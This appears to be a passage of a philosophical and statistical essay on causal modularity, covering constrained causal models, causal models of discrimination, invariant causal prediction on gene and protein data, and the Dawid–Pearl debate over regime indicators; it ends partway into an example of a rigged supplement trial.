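Leaving out total cholesterol can be inconvenient. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out in *Causal Models with Constraints* that doctors find it very hard to measure LDL directly, so they estimate it from the total, HDL and the level of certain other fats in the blood. A standard causal model cannot include the total along with its parts, because it would let someone set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 + 70 is 190.

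Beckers and colleagues solve this by separating causal equations from constraints. In the two-component example, LDL and HDL have causal equations, while the total has only the constraint "total = LDL + HDL". Changing LDL therefore changes the total. If someone sets the total to 200 while keeping both causal equations, the model has no solution, because LDL and HDL still add up to 180.

Such an intervention makes sense only if one "disconnects" at least one component from its causal equation, so that it can adjust. If only LDL adjusts, it rises to 150 and HDL stays at 50. If only HDL adjusts, it rises to 70. If both can adjust, any pair that adds up to 200 is a solution, which is the ambiguous intervention of Spirtes and Scheines.

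In a geometrical example, the choice can correspond to different physical movements. A point is 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 units above it, and someone wants to move it until it is 4 units to the right. Sliding it horizontally keeps its height at 4. Sliding it directly away from the origin keeps its angle fixed and raises its height to about 5.3. Rotating it around the origin keeps its distance from the origin fixed and lowers its height to 3. The instruction "disconnect" selects among such changes when variables are related by definition, as Mooij's choice of equation does for the bathtub.

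Beckers and colleagues prove that a statement is true after a variable has been disconnected if and only if it would be true whatever value someone gave that variable, so disconnecting a variable is not a new kind of physical action. An ambiguous intervention therefore supports only conclusions that hold however someone carries it out. If an intervention raises total cholesterol from 180 to 200, for example, it follows that LDL or HDL has risen, but not that the risk of heart disease has.

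Constraints also allow researchers to combine studies that describe the same thing differently, such as one that records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The combined model keeps the causal mechanisms modular but drops the assumption that people can set every variable independently of the rest. The modeller also has to know the variables' definitions, which are easy to establish for a sum or a unit of measurement but may be controversial for a social category.

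### Sex in a model of university admissions

Lily Hu, who works on applied mathematics and philosophy, and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann think models of discrimination mistake relations of this kind for causal ones. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with lower acceptance rates.

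Pearl's graph of the case has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and arrows from both to admission. He interprets the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, one imagines fixing everyone's department and then changing only their sex, or the sex listed on their application form. This requires modularity, because the mechanism that determines admission must stay the same when someone sets the other two variables.

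Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the graph treats sex as a bodily trait, like having size 8 feet, that exists on its own and then produces social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose that being a woman in a certain society partly consists in being expected to study literature rather than engineering. These expectations would then be part of sex, as LDL is part of total cholesterol, and nobody could change them while leaving sex as it was, even in principle.

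This claim is about meaning, so the fact that scientists often study interventions they cannot perform does not answer it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also connect the claim to why discrimination is wrong. Treating people badly because of their shoe size would be irrational or mean, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because shoe size lacks the social meaning of sex. They propose diagrams that show which features make up a social category, and want researchers to ask how the category's meaning would change if those features were different.

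Defenders of causal models can reply that they can change what a decision-maker sees instead of changing anyone's sex or race, much as Pearl suggested changing what employers believe about an applicant's gender. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Researchers can change the name without changing the rest of the résumé, and random assignment rules out the usual sources of confounding.

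A model of names is therefore much closer to being modular than a model of race. But it shows only that names affect callbacks. To conclude that employers discriminated by *race*, researchers need to explain why a name counts as part of race, or as a sign of it, when a typeface would not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can fairly say that this explanation depends on the social meaning of names, which the causal graph does not contain. The name may also change how employers interpret the rest of the résumé, such as the applicant's university.

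### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree that replacing race with names, signals or perceptions does not solve the problem. To keep race itself as a cause, they put it in a separate model from the features that constitute it. One model represents those features in detail, and a simpler one represents race as a single variable.

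They illustrate this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet and cyan, and a simpler one contains only "red" and "blue". An alignment specifies which shades belong to which colour. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening on the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the colour. The bird passes this test because it treats crimson and scarlet alike. Total cholesterol fails it because two ways of reaching 200 lead to risks of 12% and 6%. Mossé and colleagues note that researchers can relax the test to allow small differences.

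To apply this to résumés, researchers have to specify an alignment between race and features such as names and education. Suppose that an employer responds as follows:

| Name | College | Callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding | historically Black | 6% |
| White-sounding | historically Black | 9% |
| White-sounding | other | 12% |

If only the name counts as part of race under the alignment, researchers hold the college fixed and find an effect of 3 percentage points. If the name and college both count, they change both and find an effect of 6 points. Researchers cannot tell from the callback rates which alignment is right. Mossé and colleagues accept that the choice involves moral as well as factual judgements, and consider it an advantage that their method makes people state it openly.

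In this framework, nobody can change race without changing some of the features that constitute it. Mossé and colleagues regard this as harmless, like the fact that nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between a category and its parts.

This answers the charge that causal models *cannot* represent a socially constructed category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's best reply is that the detailed model may have the same difficulty. What a college on a résumé means to an employer may itself depend on race, so the name and the college may not have separate mechanisms either. They could add that the alignment now settles the most important question, what race consists of, before any causal analysis begins. Mossé and colleagues would partly agree, but they think causal models can include social norms too. Such models could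 distinguish worse treatment due to a person's membership of a group from worse treatment due to the norms that define the group.

The detailed model can predict the effect of changing a name, a college or both, but it does not specify which of these changes amounts to a change of race. American courts face this question too. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In the example above, the result of this test would depend on whether a name and a college count as one thing or two.

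## Invariance across experiments as evidence, 2005 to 2026

Examples like the bathtub show that modularity can fail, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers need measurements of the same system under several interventions. Modularity has a consequence that such data can contradict. If nobody has intervened on a variable Y, its distribution given its true parents should be the same in every experiment. If E records which experiment a measurement comes from, much like one of Dawid's regime indicators, this means

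Y ⊥ E | parents of Y

The obstacle is that researchers usually don't know the parents.

### Searching for a stable set of causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the problem around. They assume that the distribution given the true parents is stable, and use this to find the parents. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

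1. List every possible set of candidate parents, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all the experiments.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and report the variables that all the remaining sets share.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a pavement wet. Each morning, she records whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The sprinkler runs on 20% of mornings in the first month. Someone then resets the timer, and the sprinkler runs on 60% of mornings in the second month. In both months, the pavement is wet on 90% of mornings when the sprinkler is on and 10% of mornings when it is off. The pavement is slippery on 80% of wet mornings and 10% of dry ones.

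| Candidate parents | Chance of a wet pavement, month 1 | Month 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 58% | Fails |
| Sprinkler | 90% if on, 10% if off | The same | Passes |
| Slipperiness | 74% if slippery | 92% if slippery | Fails |
| Both | 99% if on and slippery, 47% if off and slippery | The same | Passes |

The two sets that pass share only the sprinkler, which is the right answer. The larger set passes because nobody interfered with the step from wet to slippery. If someone scattered sand in a third month, so that wet pavements were rarely slippery, the larger set would fail too. With data from only one month, every set would pass, including the empty one, so the method would report no causes.

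The method can report a false cause only if the true set of parents fails its test. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%, however many sets the researcher tries. Peters and colleagues confirmed this on 100 kinds of simulated system. In some of them, rival methods reported false causes at least 40% of the time. Because the simulated systems were modular by construction, the simulations tested the statistics but not the modularity assumption.

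The researcher doesn't need to know which variables an intervention affected, as long as Y was not one of them. The groups of data don't have to come from experiments. Peters and colleagues analysed records of 4,739 American school pupils, divided by whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away. They looked for sets of attributes that predicted equally well in both groups who would get a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed, and only two attributes had a clear effect in all of them: the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree. This is evidence that the relation between these attributes and getting a degree is the same for pupils who live near a college and those who live far away. Coaching pupils for the test still might not lead more of them to get degrees, since it might raise their scores without improving whatever else helps them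 through college.

### What a failed test can mean

Now suppose that in the second month's records the pavement is wet on 30% of the mornings with the sprinkler off, up from 10%. All four sets then fail, and the method reports nothing. Several explanations fit the same figures:

- **A broken mechanism.** The extra watering has soaked the ground, so the pavement stays wet even on mornings when the sprinkler is off.
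- **A missing variable.** It rained more in the second month, and the researcher did not record rain.
- **An intervention that reached something else.** The person who reset the timer also hosed down the pavement on some mornings.
- **Selective records.** In the second month, the caretaker often skipped the record on mornings when the sprinkler was off and the pavement was dry.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) works out the second and fourth cases for linear equations. Suppose X depends on a recorded cause W and, with weight α, on an unrecorded cause Z. If the average of Z rises by δ from one experiment to the next, the average of X at every value of W rises by αδ, even though the equation for X has not changed.

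The first of the four explanations counts most clearly against modularity. The third counts against it only if hosing the pavement was part of the intervention on the sprinkler. Anyone who refuses to count interventions with side effects can explain away every failure this way.

A passed test covers only the experiments already done, and it may miss a real change if the sample is small.

### Deleting genes in yeast

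Peters and colleagues also tried their method on yeast data that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. The data contain the activity levels of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary yeast as one experiment and the altered strains as another. They divided the altered strains into three groups and predicted the effects of the deletions in each group without using that group's data. When looking for the causes of a gene's activity, they also left out any strain that lacked that gene.

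A prediction that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of pairs meet this standard. The method made eight predictions that the data could check, and six were correct. Each rival method got only one or two of its eight strongest predictions right, and random guessing would get five or more of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. The method's success rate depended on the settings, and with a looser requirement for model fit it fell to nine of 21.

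These results suggest that some relations between genes are stable enough to predict the effects of new deletions. They are weak evidence about modularity in yeast as a whole, because the method made checkable predictions about only eight of the more than nine million pairs of a deleted gene and another gene. The second experiment also pooled about a thousand different deletions, so a mechanism that changed under only one of them could easily go unnoticed. And a correct prediction shows only that deleting one gene affected another, which could happen even if the deletion also disturbed other mechanisms.

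Peters and colleagues list possible reasons for the two wrong predictions, including chance, hidden variables and a deletion that "changed other parts of the network". They could not check the last reason. Repeating the deletion experiments would have helped them identify errors due to chance.

### Proteins in immune cells

In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in individual human immune cells. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) describes a version of this dataset with 1,800 samples from cells without a targeted intervention and 3,600 from cells in which a chemical activated or inhibited one of five molecules. Sachs and colleagues inferred a causal graph from their data and compared it with the 18 causal links that biologists expected from about two decades of separate experiments. The graph lacked three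 of these links and reversed one. It also contained two unexpected links, and a further experiment confirmed one of them.

Sachs and colleagues assumed that each chemical acted only on its intended target. In *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy added the chemicals to the graph as variables and inferred from the data which molecules each one affected. The resulting models fitted better than models built on the assumed targets. Eaton and Murphy concluded that most of the chemicals acted on several molecules, which researchers call a "fat-hand" intervention.

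Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, offered another explanation. The instruments measured how much of each molecule a cell contained, but most of the chemicals changed how active a molecule was. Suppose each unit of protein A normally adds two units of protein B, and an inhibitor halves A's activity. The amount of A stays the same, but each unit now adds only one unit of B. In a graph of amounts, the inhibitor changes B's mechanism and leaves A's unchanged, whereas modularity requires an intervention on A to do the opposite. If the graph also contains a variable for A's activity, the inhibitor changes only that variable's mechanism, not B's. Feedback between the molecules could spread the effects further.

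Other researchers doubt that the experiments had side effects. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) analyzes 7,466 samples with a method that allows for unintended targets. It concludes that the data may contain none, which is expected because Sachs and colleagues designed the experiments carefully to avoid them. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) used eight of the 14 experimental conditions. They found that methods that accept the stated targets produce fairly consistent graphs, while methods that learn the targets from the data agree less. They suggest that the data may contain too little information to learn both the graph and the targets.

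The true graph is also uncertain. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) still uses a 20-arrow version as a benchmark, but acknowledges doubts about side effects, feedback and hidden common causes. Since nobody is certain of the graph or the targets, these data cannot show how many of the mechanisms were modular.

Similar problems have appeared in other data. In *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data*, Triantafillou, Lagani and colleagues (2017) analysed a large collection of later measurements of immune cells. Their causal predictions held up across independent data from two studies but often disagreed with a standard database of biological pathways. The agreement between the studies is unlikely to be due to chance, but hidden causes common to both could also produce it.

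Biologists can also alter genes directly, which avoids some of the side effects of drugs. *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* recommends using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to test whether a gene thought to regulate others changes their activity. But *Exploiting fluctuations in gene expression to detect causal interactions between genes* warns that genetic changes can push a cell out of its normal working range, and that after a large enough disturbance one should expect everything in the cell to affect everything else. If so, a mechanism might be stable when a gene becomes slightly less active but not when the gene is missing.

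### Machines with known mechanisms

To avoid these uncertainties, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices whose physics is well understood (*The Causal Chambers*, 2024). The wind tunnel has two fans, several barometers and an adjustable hatch. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and sensors before, between and after the filters. Apart from camera images, the light tunnel provides 41 variables, 32 of which the computer can set, and the wind tunnel provides 32, of which it can set 21. Gamella and colleagues drew a causal graph for each device from the physics and from experiments, then checked both graphs with further randomised experiments.

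One test used linear regression to predict the reading of the first light sensor, whose parents in the graph are the red, green and blue settings of the light source. Some of the models also included variables that do not affect the reading. The test then compared the models' errors under interventions on the light source, a filter and the settings of other sensors. The model with only the three parents had the most stable error across all these interventions. Models with additional variables were more accurate on the original data but became less accurate when an intervention affected those variables. For example, a second sensor's reading predicts the first's well until someone changes the second sensor's settings.

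This is what modularity predicts, and here the researchers knew what they had changed. But they had designed the chambers so that a computer could control many parts separately, which makes them more like a sprinkler system than a cell. Gamella and colleagues caution that methods that work on the chambers may not work on more complex systems. Even the chambers have hidden common causes, since the air pressure outside affects all the barometers.

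A standard method for inferring causal graphs from time series did about as well as random guessing on data from the wind tunnel chamber, although it was designed for that kind of data. So when such a method fails to recover the expected graph of a cell, the problem may be the method rather than the cell's mechanisms.

### Mechanisms that carry no information about each other

In 2010 Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf formalized the idea that mechanisms typically carry no information about one another. In their version, knowing one mechanism does not help shorten the description of another. This idea and modularity are both called "independent mechanisms".

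Unlike modularity, this principle can suggest the direction of causation without any interventions. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and y = x². The values of y then bunch near 0, with probability density 1/(2√y). If y were the cause, the mechanism would be x = √y, whose slope is also 1/(2√y). The density of the cause would exactly match the slope of the mechanism, which is an implausible coincidence if the two are unrelated. The principle therefore favours x as the cause. Peters and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction does not use this kind of information.

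Neither modularity nor the principle implies the other. Lange and Kording's light switches illustrate modularity without the principle. In the exercise-course example, the rates at which patients choose treatment may give no information about their recovery rates, but the recovery mechanism still changes when the hospital makes the course compulsory. Correctly guessing the direction of causation is therefore not evidence that a mechanism will stay the same under an intervention.

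### Few changes at a time

Another hypothesis, called sparse mechanism shift, holds that usually only a few mechanisms differ when circumstances change, for example between two hospitals or two experiments. Pearl had suggested this in 2000.

It can help to choose between graphs that fit equally well in any one place. In the barometer example, pressure is low on 30% of days, and the needle reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Suppose that in a second town pressure is low on 60% of days and the barometers work in the same way:

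| Graph | Quantity | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure → needle | Chance of low pressure | 30% | 60% |
| | Chance of a low reading, given low pressure | 90% | 90% |
| Needle → pressure | Chance of a low reading | 34% | 58% |
| | Chance of low pressure, given a low reading | 79% | 93% |

The first graph needs one mechanism to differ between the towns and the second needs two, so the hypothesis favours the first. But modularity does not imply that changes are rare. A third town, for example, might differ in both climate and make of barometer.

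Nanavati and colleagues assume that each mechanism differs between fewer than half of all pairs of experiments, and that different mechanisms change independently. They consider this realistic in biology because interventions usually target one feature at a time. If several mechanisms keep changing together, Nanavati and colleagues infer that something has distorted the data and try to identify it. A hidden common cause makes only its direct effects seem to change, whereas selective recording also distorts variables further upstream. In the pavement example, unrecorded rain would alter only the figures for wetness. A caretaker who didn't record dry mornings when the sprinkler was off would also make the sprinkler seem to run more often than its timer allowed.

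To test this, they removed the protein PKC from Sachs's data, making it a hidden common cause. Their method correctly detected a hidden cause and identified three of the four molecules that PKC affects directly in the standard graph, along with two further downstream.

In the full data on all 11 molecules, the method found three pairs whose mechanisms tended to change together: Akt and Mek, PKA and PKC, and Plcg and P38. Nanavati and colleagues attribute this to known interactions between signalling pathways and to shared regulation. But a chemical would produce the same pattern if it acted on both Akt and Mek, as Eaton and Murphy's account implies, or if it changed the activity of a single protein that affects both, as in Mooij and Heskes's account. The method cannot rule out either possibility, because it assumes that the experiments change different mechanisms independently. Repeating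 the experiment with a chemically unrelated inhibitor of the same protein could help, since the new inhibitor would probably have different side effects.

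## Dawid and Pearl on where causal assumptions come from, 2021 to 2025

Researchers with data from several experiments can check whether a mechanism stays the same, but those with only observational data have to decide whether to assume it does. Between 2021 and 2024, Dawid, Pearl and others argued in the *Journal of Causal Inference* about what could justify that decision. Dawid had earlier used augmented DAGs, which include regime indicators as nodes, but had said little about why anyone should believe one. He tries to fill this gap in his 2021 paper.

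### Deciding whether to take an aspirin

Dawid starts with a person who has a headache and is deciding whether to take two aspirins. The decision requires only two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one with the tablets and one without. The person can estimate these from data on other people if they consider everyone in the group, including themselves, *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two members would not change the person's expectations. A woman of 20 with a severe headache might reasonably doubt this if a trial had admitted only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches. Dawid also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which excludes vaccines that protect the unvaccinated.

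Exchangeability is easier to defend before anyone has taken a treatment. Suppose evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and people mostly take aspirin in the evening. Headaches will then last longer on average among people who took aspirin than among those who did not, even if aspirin has no effect. Dawid therefore separates the selection of a treatment from its administration.

### The treatment a patient would have had

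In the hospital example from the section on Pearl, half the patients are severe cases, and 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients choose treatment. Let X be the treatment a patient receives, and X* the treatment they would have received if left alone. Dawid calls X* the intention-to-treat variable. If nobody intervenes, X and X* are equal. If the hospital treats everyone, X is 1 for every patient, but X* is still 1 for half of them.

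X* may sound counterfactual, but Dawid has in mind a moment after selection and before treatment, when someone could still stop a patient from taking the tablets. The recovery rates in the example are:

| | Would choose treatment (X* = 1) | Would not (X* = 0) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 58% | 62% | 60% |
| Hospital treats everyone | 58% | 82% | 70% |
| Hospital treats no one | 38% | 62% | 50% |

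**Distributional consistency** means that imposing a treatment makes no difference to people who would have had it anyway. It holds here because 58% of the patients who would choose treatment recover, whether they choose it or the hospital imposes it. Of the others, 62% recover, whether they decline treatment or the hospital withholds it. Cartwright had attacked a similar axiom of Pearl's, arguing that a law fixing a price can have effects even if the price would have been the same without it.

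**Ignorability** means that when someone imposes a treatment, the outcome does not depend on X*, the treatment the patient would have chosen. It fails for the patients as a whole. If the hospital treats everyone, 58% of those who would have chosen treatment recover, compared with 82% of the rest, who are mostly mild cases. But it holds within each level of severity. For example, a severe patient who is treated has a 50% chance of recovery, whatever they would have chosen.

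Dawid also assumes that severity and X* have the same distribution in every regime, since both precede any intervention on the treatment.

### Deriving the invariance

These assumptions imply that a treatment works equally well whether patients choose it or the hospital imposes it, provided we compare patients of equal severity. For severe patients, the argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody intervenes, the severe patients who receive treatment are those with X* = 1, and 50% of them recover.
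2. By distributional consistency, 50% of these same patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone.
3. By ignorability, severe patients with X* = 0 would then recover at the same rate.
4. So if the hospital treated everyone, 50% of all severe patients would recover.

In symbols, with F_X as the regime indicator and ∅ meaning that nobody intervenes:

P(y | X = x, z, F_X = ∅) = P(y | X* = x, z, F_X = x) = P(y | z, F_X = x)

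The first equality is distributional consistency and the second is ignorability. Together they give Y ⊥ F_X | (X, Z), the invariance that back-door adjustment requires. Random assignment would make ignorability hold even without conditioning on Z. Dawid then drops X* from the graph, since its only purpose was to justify the conditional independence.

The exercise course, which does nothing for patients ordered to take it, shows that the assumption in step 2 matters for modularity. Ignorability given severity holds, because if the hospital orders everyone to take the course, 30% of severe patients recover, whatever they would have chosen. The argument still fails at step 2, because patients who would have chosen the course recover less often when ordered to take it than when they choose it themselves.

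Dawid demands good reasons for ignorability but takes distributional consistency "for granted" in his derivations. He argues that when we learn that someone received a treatment with nobody intervening, we learn that they were selected for it and that they got it. Both are also true of a selected patient on whom someone imposes the treatment. But in the exercise example, it also matters that nobody gave the patient an order. Dawid later acknowledges that distributional consistency has "some empirical bite".

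Ordinary records cannot test ignorability because X and X* are always equal in them, so they contain no treated patients who would have chosen no treatment. A hospital could instead ask patients what they would choose, then assign some of them a treatment at random and let the rest choose for themselves. If the patients answered honestly, the hospital could test ignorability by comparing patients who had different preferences but were assigned the same treatment. It could test distributional consistency by comparing patients who were assigned their preferred treatment with similar patients who chose it themselves.

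### How much ignorability a whole graph needs

Dawid extends the argument to any DAG that correctly represents the independences in the observational data. One lists the variables in the order in which they arise and marks those that someone might set. The theorem then makes two assumptions about each marked variable:

- Setting it, or setting a later variable, does not change the distribution of anything that arises earlier, or of the value the variable would have had if left alone.
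- Everything that arises later may depend on the actual values of the variables so far, but not on whether anyone set them or on what they would have been otherwise.

If both hold for every marked variable, one can add an indicator to each of them, and the resulting augmented DAG is correct.

The order of events often makes the first assumption plausible. The second is a strong form of ignorability (with distributional consistency built in), and Dawid warns that it needs "correspondingly strong justification". For example, the graph "fever → days in bed" fits any observational data, because it implies no independences. If a drug lowers a patient's temperature from 40 °C to 37 °C, ignorability implies that the patient will spend no longer in bed than someone whose temperature would have been 37 °C without the drug. That is false if an infection causes both the fever and the need for rest.

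A Pearlian DAG allows interventions on every variable, so a researcher who justifies the DAG in this way needs such an argument for every variable except the last. A graph of 20 variables requires 19 arguments, each covering all later variables.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl replied in September 2022. He accepted that Dawid's framework can handle interventions, including everything the do-calculus can do, but objected that it cannot answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient recovered *because* of a treatment. His main criticism was that the causal knowledge in an augmented DAG must already be in the plain graph.

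To illustrate Pearl's argument, suppose general health affects both exercise and blood pressure, and exercise affects blood pressure. If we reverse all three arrows, the new graph fits the same data, because neither graph implies any independences. But if we add an indicator for whether we intervene on exercise, the original graph implies that making people exercise leaves their general health unchanged, while the reversed graph implies that it leaves their blood pressure unchanged. We cannot tell from the independences among the three variables which graph is right. Whoever drew the arrows must have known something more, so Pearl asks why anyone should clutter the graph with indicators.

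Pearl also suggests that people store this knowledge by remembering "who listens to whom". We know that roosters do not cause the sunrise, and we did not learn it from statements about conditional independence. Pearl writes that after 37 years of using Dawid's notation, he can still stare at four such statements and wonder whether he has left out a symbol. With a graph, he may be unsure whether an arrow belongs there, but he never doubts that the graph represents what he does know.

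Pearl offers two alternatives for readers who dislike the metaphor of listening. They can look for the sources of variation in Y and draw an arrow to Y from each direct source. Or they can ask whether Y is a function of X and other factors, where X makes a difference to Y for at least one individual.

Pearl adds that arrows have meaning even for variables nobody can manipulate. "The moon causes tides" is an ordinary causal statement, and he thinks we can understand it without "phantom interventions" on the moon's position.

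### Dawid's answer

Dawid answered in November that Pearl's starting graph is already an augmented DAG, drawn without its indicators. He said he had never proposed adding indicators to an arbitrary graph that fits the data. He would start from the augmented graph that expresses his causal assumptions, so the two graphs in Pearl's example would never look alike to him.

This is a fair description of how Dawid usually works, but his 2021 theorem does start from an observational DAG, which also supplies the order in which the variables arise. Pearl is therefore right that independences alone are not enough. However, Dawid explicitly states that the theorem also needs an order of events and ignorability at each variable that someone might set.

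Dawid considers "listening" an obscure metaphor and does not think functions make it clearer. His survey *What Is a Causal Graph?* contains a reason for this doubt, which is that any variable can be written as a function of any other variable and an error term. In the barometer example, suppose the error term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the needle reads low, the pressure is low if the error term is below 0.79. When the needle reads high, the pressure is low if the error term is below 0.05. This function reproduces the data almost exactly, yet moving the needle does not change the pressure. Pearl would say it is the wrong function because the pressure does not respond to the needle. That is true, but it relies on the idea of one variable responding to another, which the function was supposed to explain.

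Dawid also questions the basic operation of structural causal models, which replaces the right-hand side of one equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Using this operation to represent an intervention requires an assumption about how the world responds to that intervention. Dawid writes that he is not aware of anyone paying attention to whether this assumption is justified in particular applications. He exaggerates, since Haavelmo, Lucas and Cartwright all discussed cases in which it is not, but he is right that the mathematics alone cannot justify it.

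Pearl had complained that Dawid's assumptions must be checked by judgement for every decision variable. Dawid replied, "But of course they must!" He said that Pearl's graphs involve the same assumptions and that he hoped Pearl would want to check them too.

### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Dawid allows for causes that people cannot manipulate. He suggests that regimes could also be different places or populations, and that a causal relation might be one that stays the same across them. His examples include Mendelian inheritance, which works the same way in every mating, and Newton's laws, which connect the moon and the tides with the fall of an apple.

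Another of his examples is a clinical test with the same error rates for everyone. The chance of infection given a positive result depends on how common the infection is, so only the direction from infection to test result is stable, as with the barometers in the previous section. This asymmetry is a reason to regard the infection as the cause, even if nobody is deliberately infected.

This is only a sketch of a theory. Two towns with the same climate and make of barometer would also show a stable relation between the needle and storms. To rule out such cases, one has to specify which places to compare, much as an experimenter must specify which interventions to consider.

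### What remains in dispute

Dawid and Pearl agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both hold that observational independences alone cannot establish a causal graph and that someone who knows the subject must supply the remaining assumptions. They also agree on what a Pearlian DAG means and which predictions follow from it.

Dawid and Pearl disagree about what to ask this expert. Pearl would ask which variables respond to which, and Dawid would ask which distributions stay the same when someone intervenes. Pearl's question is probably easier to answer and is a good way to find missing or unnecessary arrows. But a correct answer to it may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. In the exercise example, an expert could rightly say that recovery depends on severity and on taking the course, and that severity affects who chooses the course. All the arrows would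 be right, but the prediction for a compulsory course would still be wrong.

Pearl could reply that recovery also "listens to" whether the hospital gave an order, but to represent this he would have to add a variable for who made the decision, with an arrow to recovery or to the patient's effort. That variable is a regime indicator. Indicators are therefore redundant only if the intervention has no side effects, and a researcher needs to find out whether it has any.

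### Interventions on some variables only

Dawid includes an indicator only for an intervention that someone might actually carry out. The computer scientist Ilya Shpitser published a comment on the 2021 paper. Dawid reports that the comment shows this restriction does not limit what researchers can derive with the do-calculus, because they need indicators only for the interventions mentioned in the question they are asking.

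Front-door adjustment is a good illustration. In Pearl's example, smoking affects cancer only through tar, and an unobserved gene may affect both smoking and cancer. The derivation described earlier goes through P(cancer | do(tar)), although setting the tar in someone's lungs is hard to imagine. Dawid gives a proof, developed with Vanessa Didelez, that uses an indicator only for smoking. It makes three assumptions:

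- The gene is equally common whether people choose to smoke or someone makes them.
- Tar depends on how much a person smokes, but not on the gene or on who made the decision.
- Given the gene and the amount of tar, cancer does not depend on smoking or on who made the decision.

These assumptions imply that

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(tar | smoking) × [Σ P(cancer | gene, tar) × P(gene)]

where the inner sum runs over the versions of the gene. Nobody has measured the gene, but in undisturbed data the part in brackets is equal to

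Σ P(cancer | smoking′, tar) × P(smoking′)

This holds because tar carries no further information about the gene once we know how much someone smokes, and smoking carries no further information about cancer once we know the gene and the tar. The result is Pearl's formula, but deriving it this way requires only three comparisons between regimes, one each for the gene, tar and cancer, rather than the 28 in a Pearlian DAG with four variables.

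Shpitser's result therefore weakens one objection to Pearl's methods. A critic who doubts that anyone could change tar alone can still accept the formula, provided the assumptions about smoking hold.

Shpitser also asked why Dawid's approach is based on DAGs. Dawid replied that it isn't, and that graphs are only a convenient way to draw some of its statements of invariance.

### Single-world intervention graphs

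Thomas Richardson and James Robins compared Dawid's framework with their own in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*. Their framework uses a separate variable, called a potential outcome, for what would happen under each treatment. For a given patient, Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it.

A single-world intervention graph, or SWIG, splits each variable that someone sets into two halves. One half is the value the variable would have had naturally and keeps the incoming arrows, while the other is the imposed value and keeps the outgoing arrows. In the hospital example, severity has arrows to the patient's own choice of treatment and to the outcome Y(x), and the imposed treatment x also has an arrow to Y(x). No arrow connects the patient's choice with the imposed treatment. It is as if someone noted which tablet the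 patient reached for, then stepped in before the patient could swallow it.

The natural half corresponds to Dawid's X*. The only path from the patient's choice to Y(x) runs through severity, so the graph implies that the choice and Y(x) are independent given severity, which is ignorability again. The graph is called "single-world" because each of its assumptions concerns one set of interventions at a time, so none of them concerns how a patient's Y(1) and Y(0) are related.

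In this framework, Richardson and Robins prove modularity from distributional consistency and one further condition for each variable. The condition is that, after an intervention, the variable's distribution given everything earlier may depend only on its parents' values, using the imposed value for any parent that has been set. They prove that this distribution is the same as the one observed without intervention for the same parent values. For a graph with five variables, two of which can be set, they need five conditions plus consistency, whereas by their count Dawid needs nine.

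They regard distributional consistency as almost a tautology. An ideal intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. By this standard, ordering patients to exercise is not an ideal intervention. The theorem is unaffected, but a hospital still has to find out whether its order is ideal before relying on the prediction.

### A rigged trial

Richardson and Robins think Dawid was wrong to drop X* from the final graph. In their example, a manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower "bad" cholesterol than people who do not. It then hires a company to run a randomised trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company rigs the software that measures cholesterol so that the trial agrees with the earlier study.

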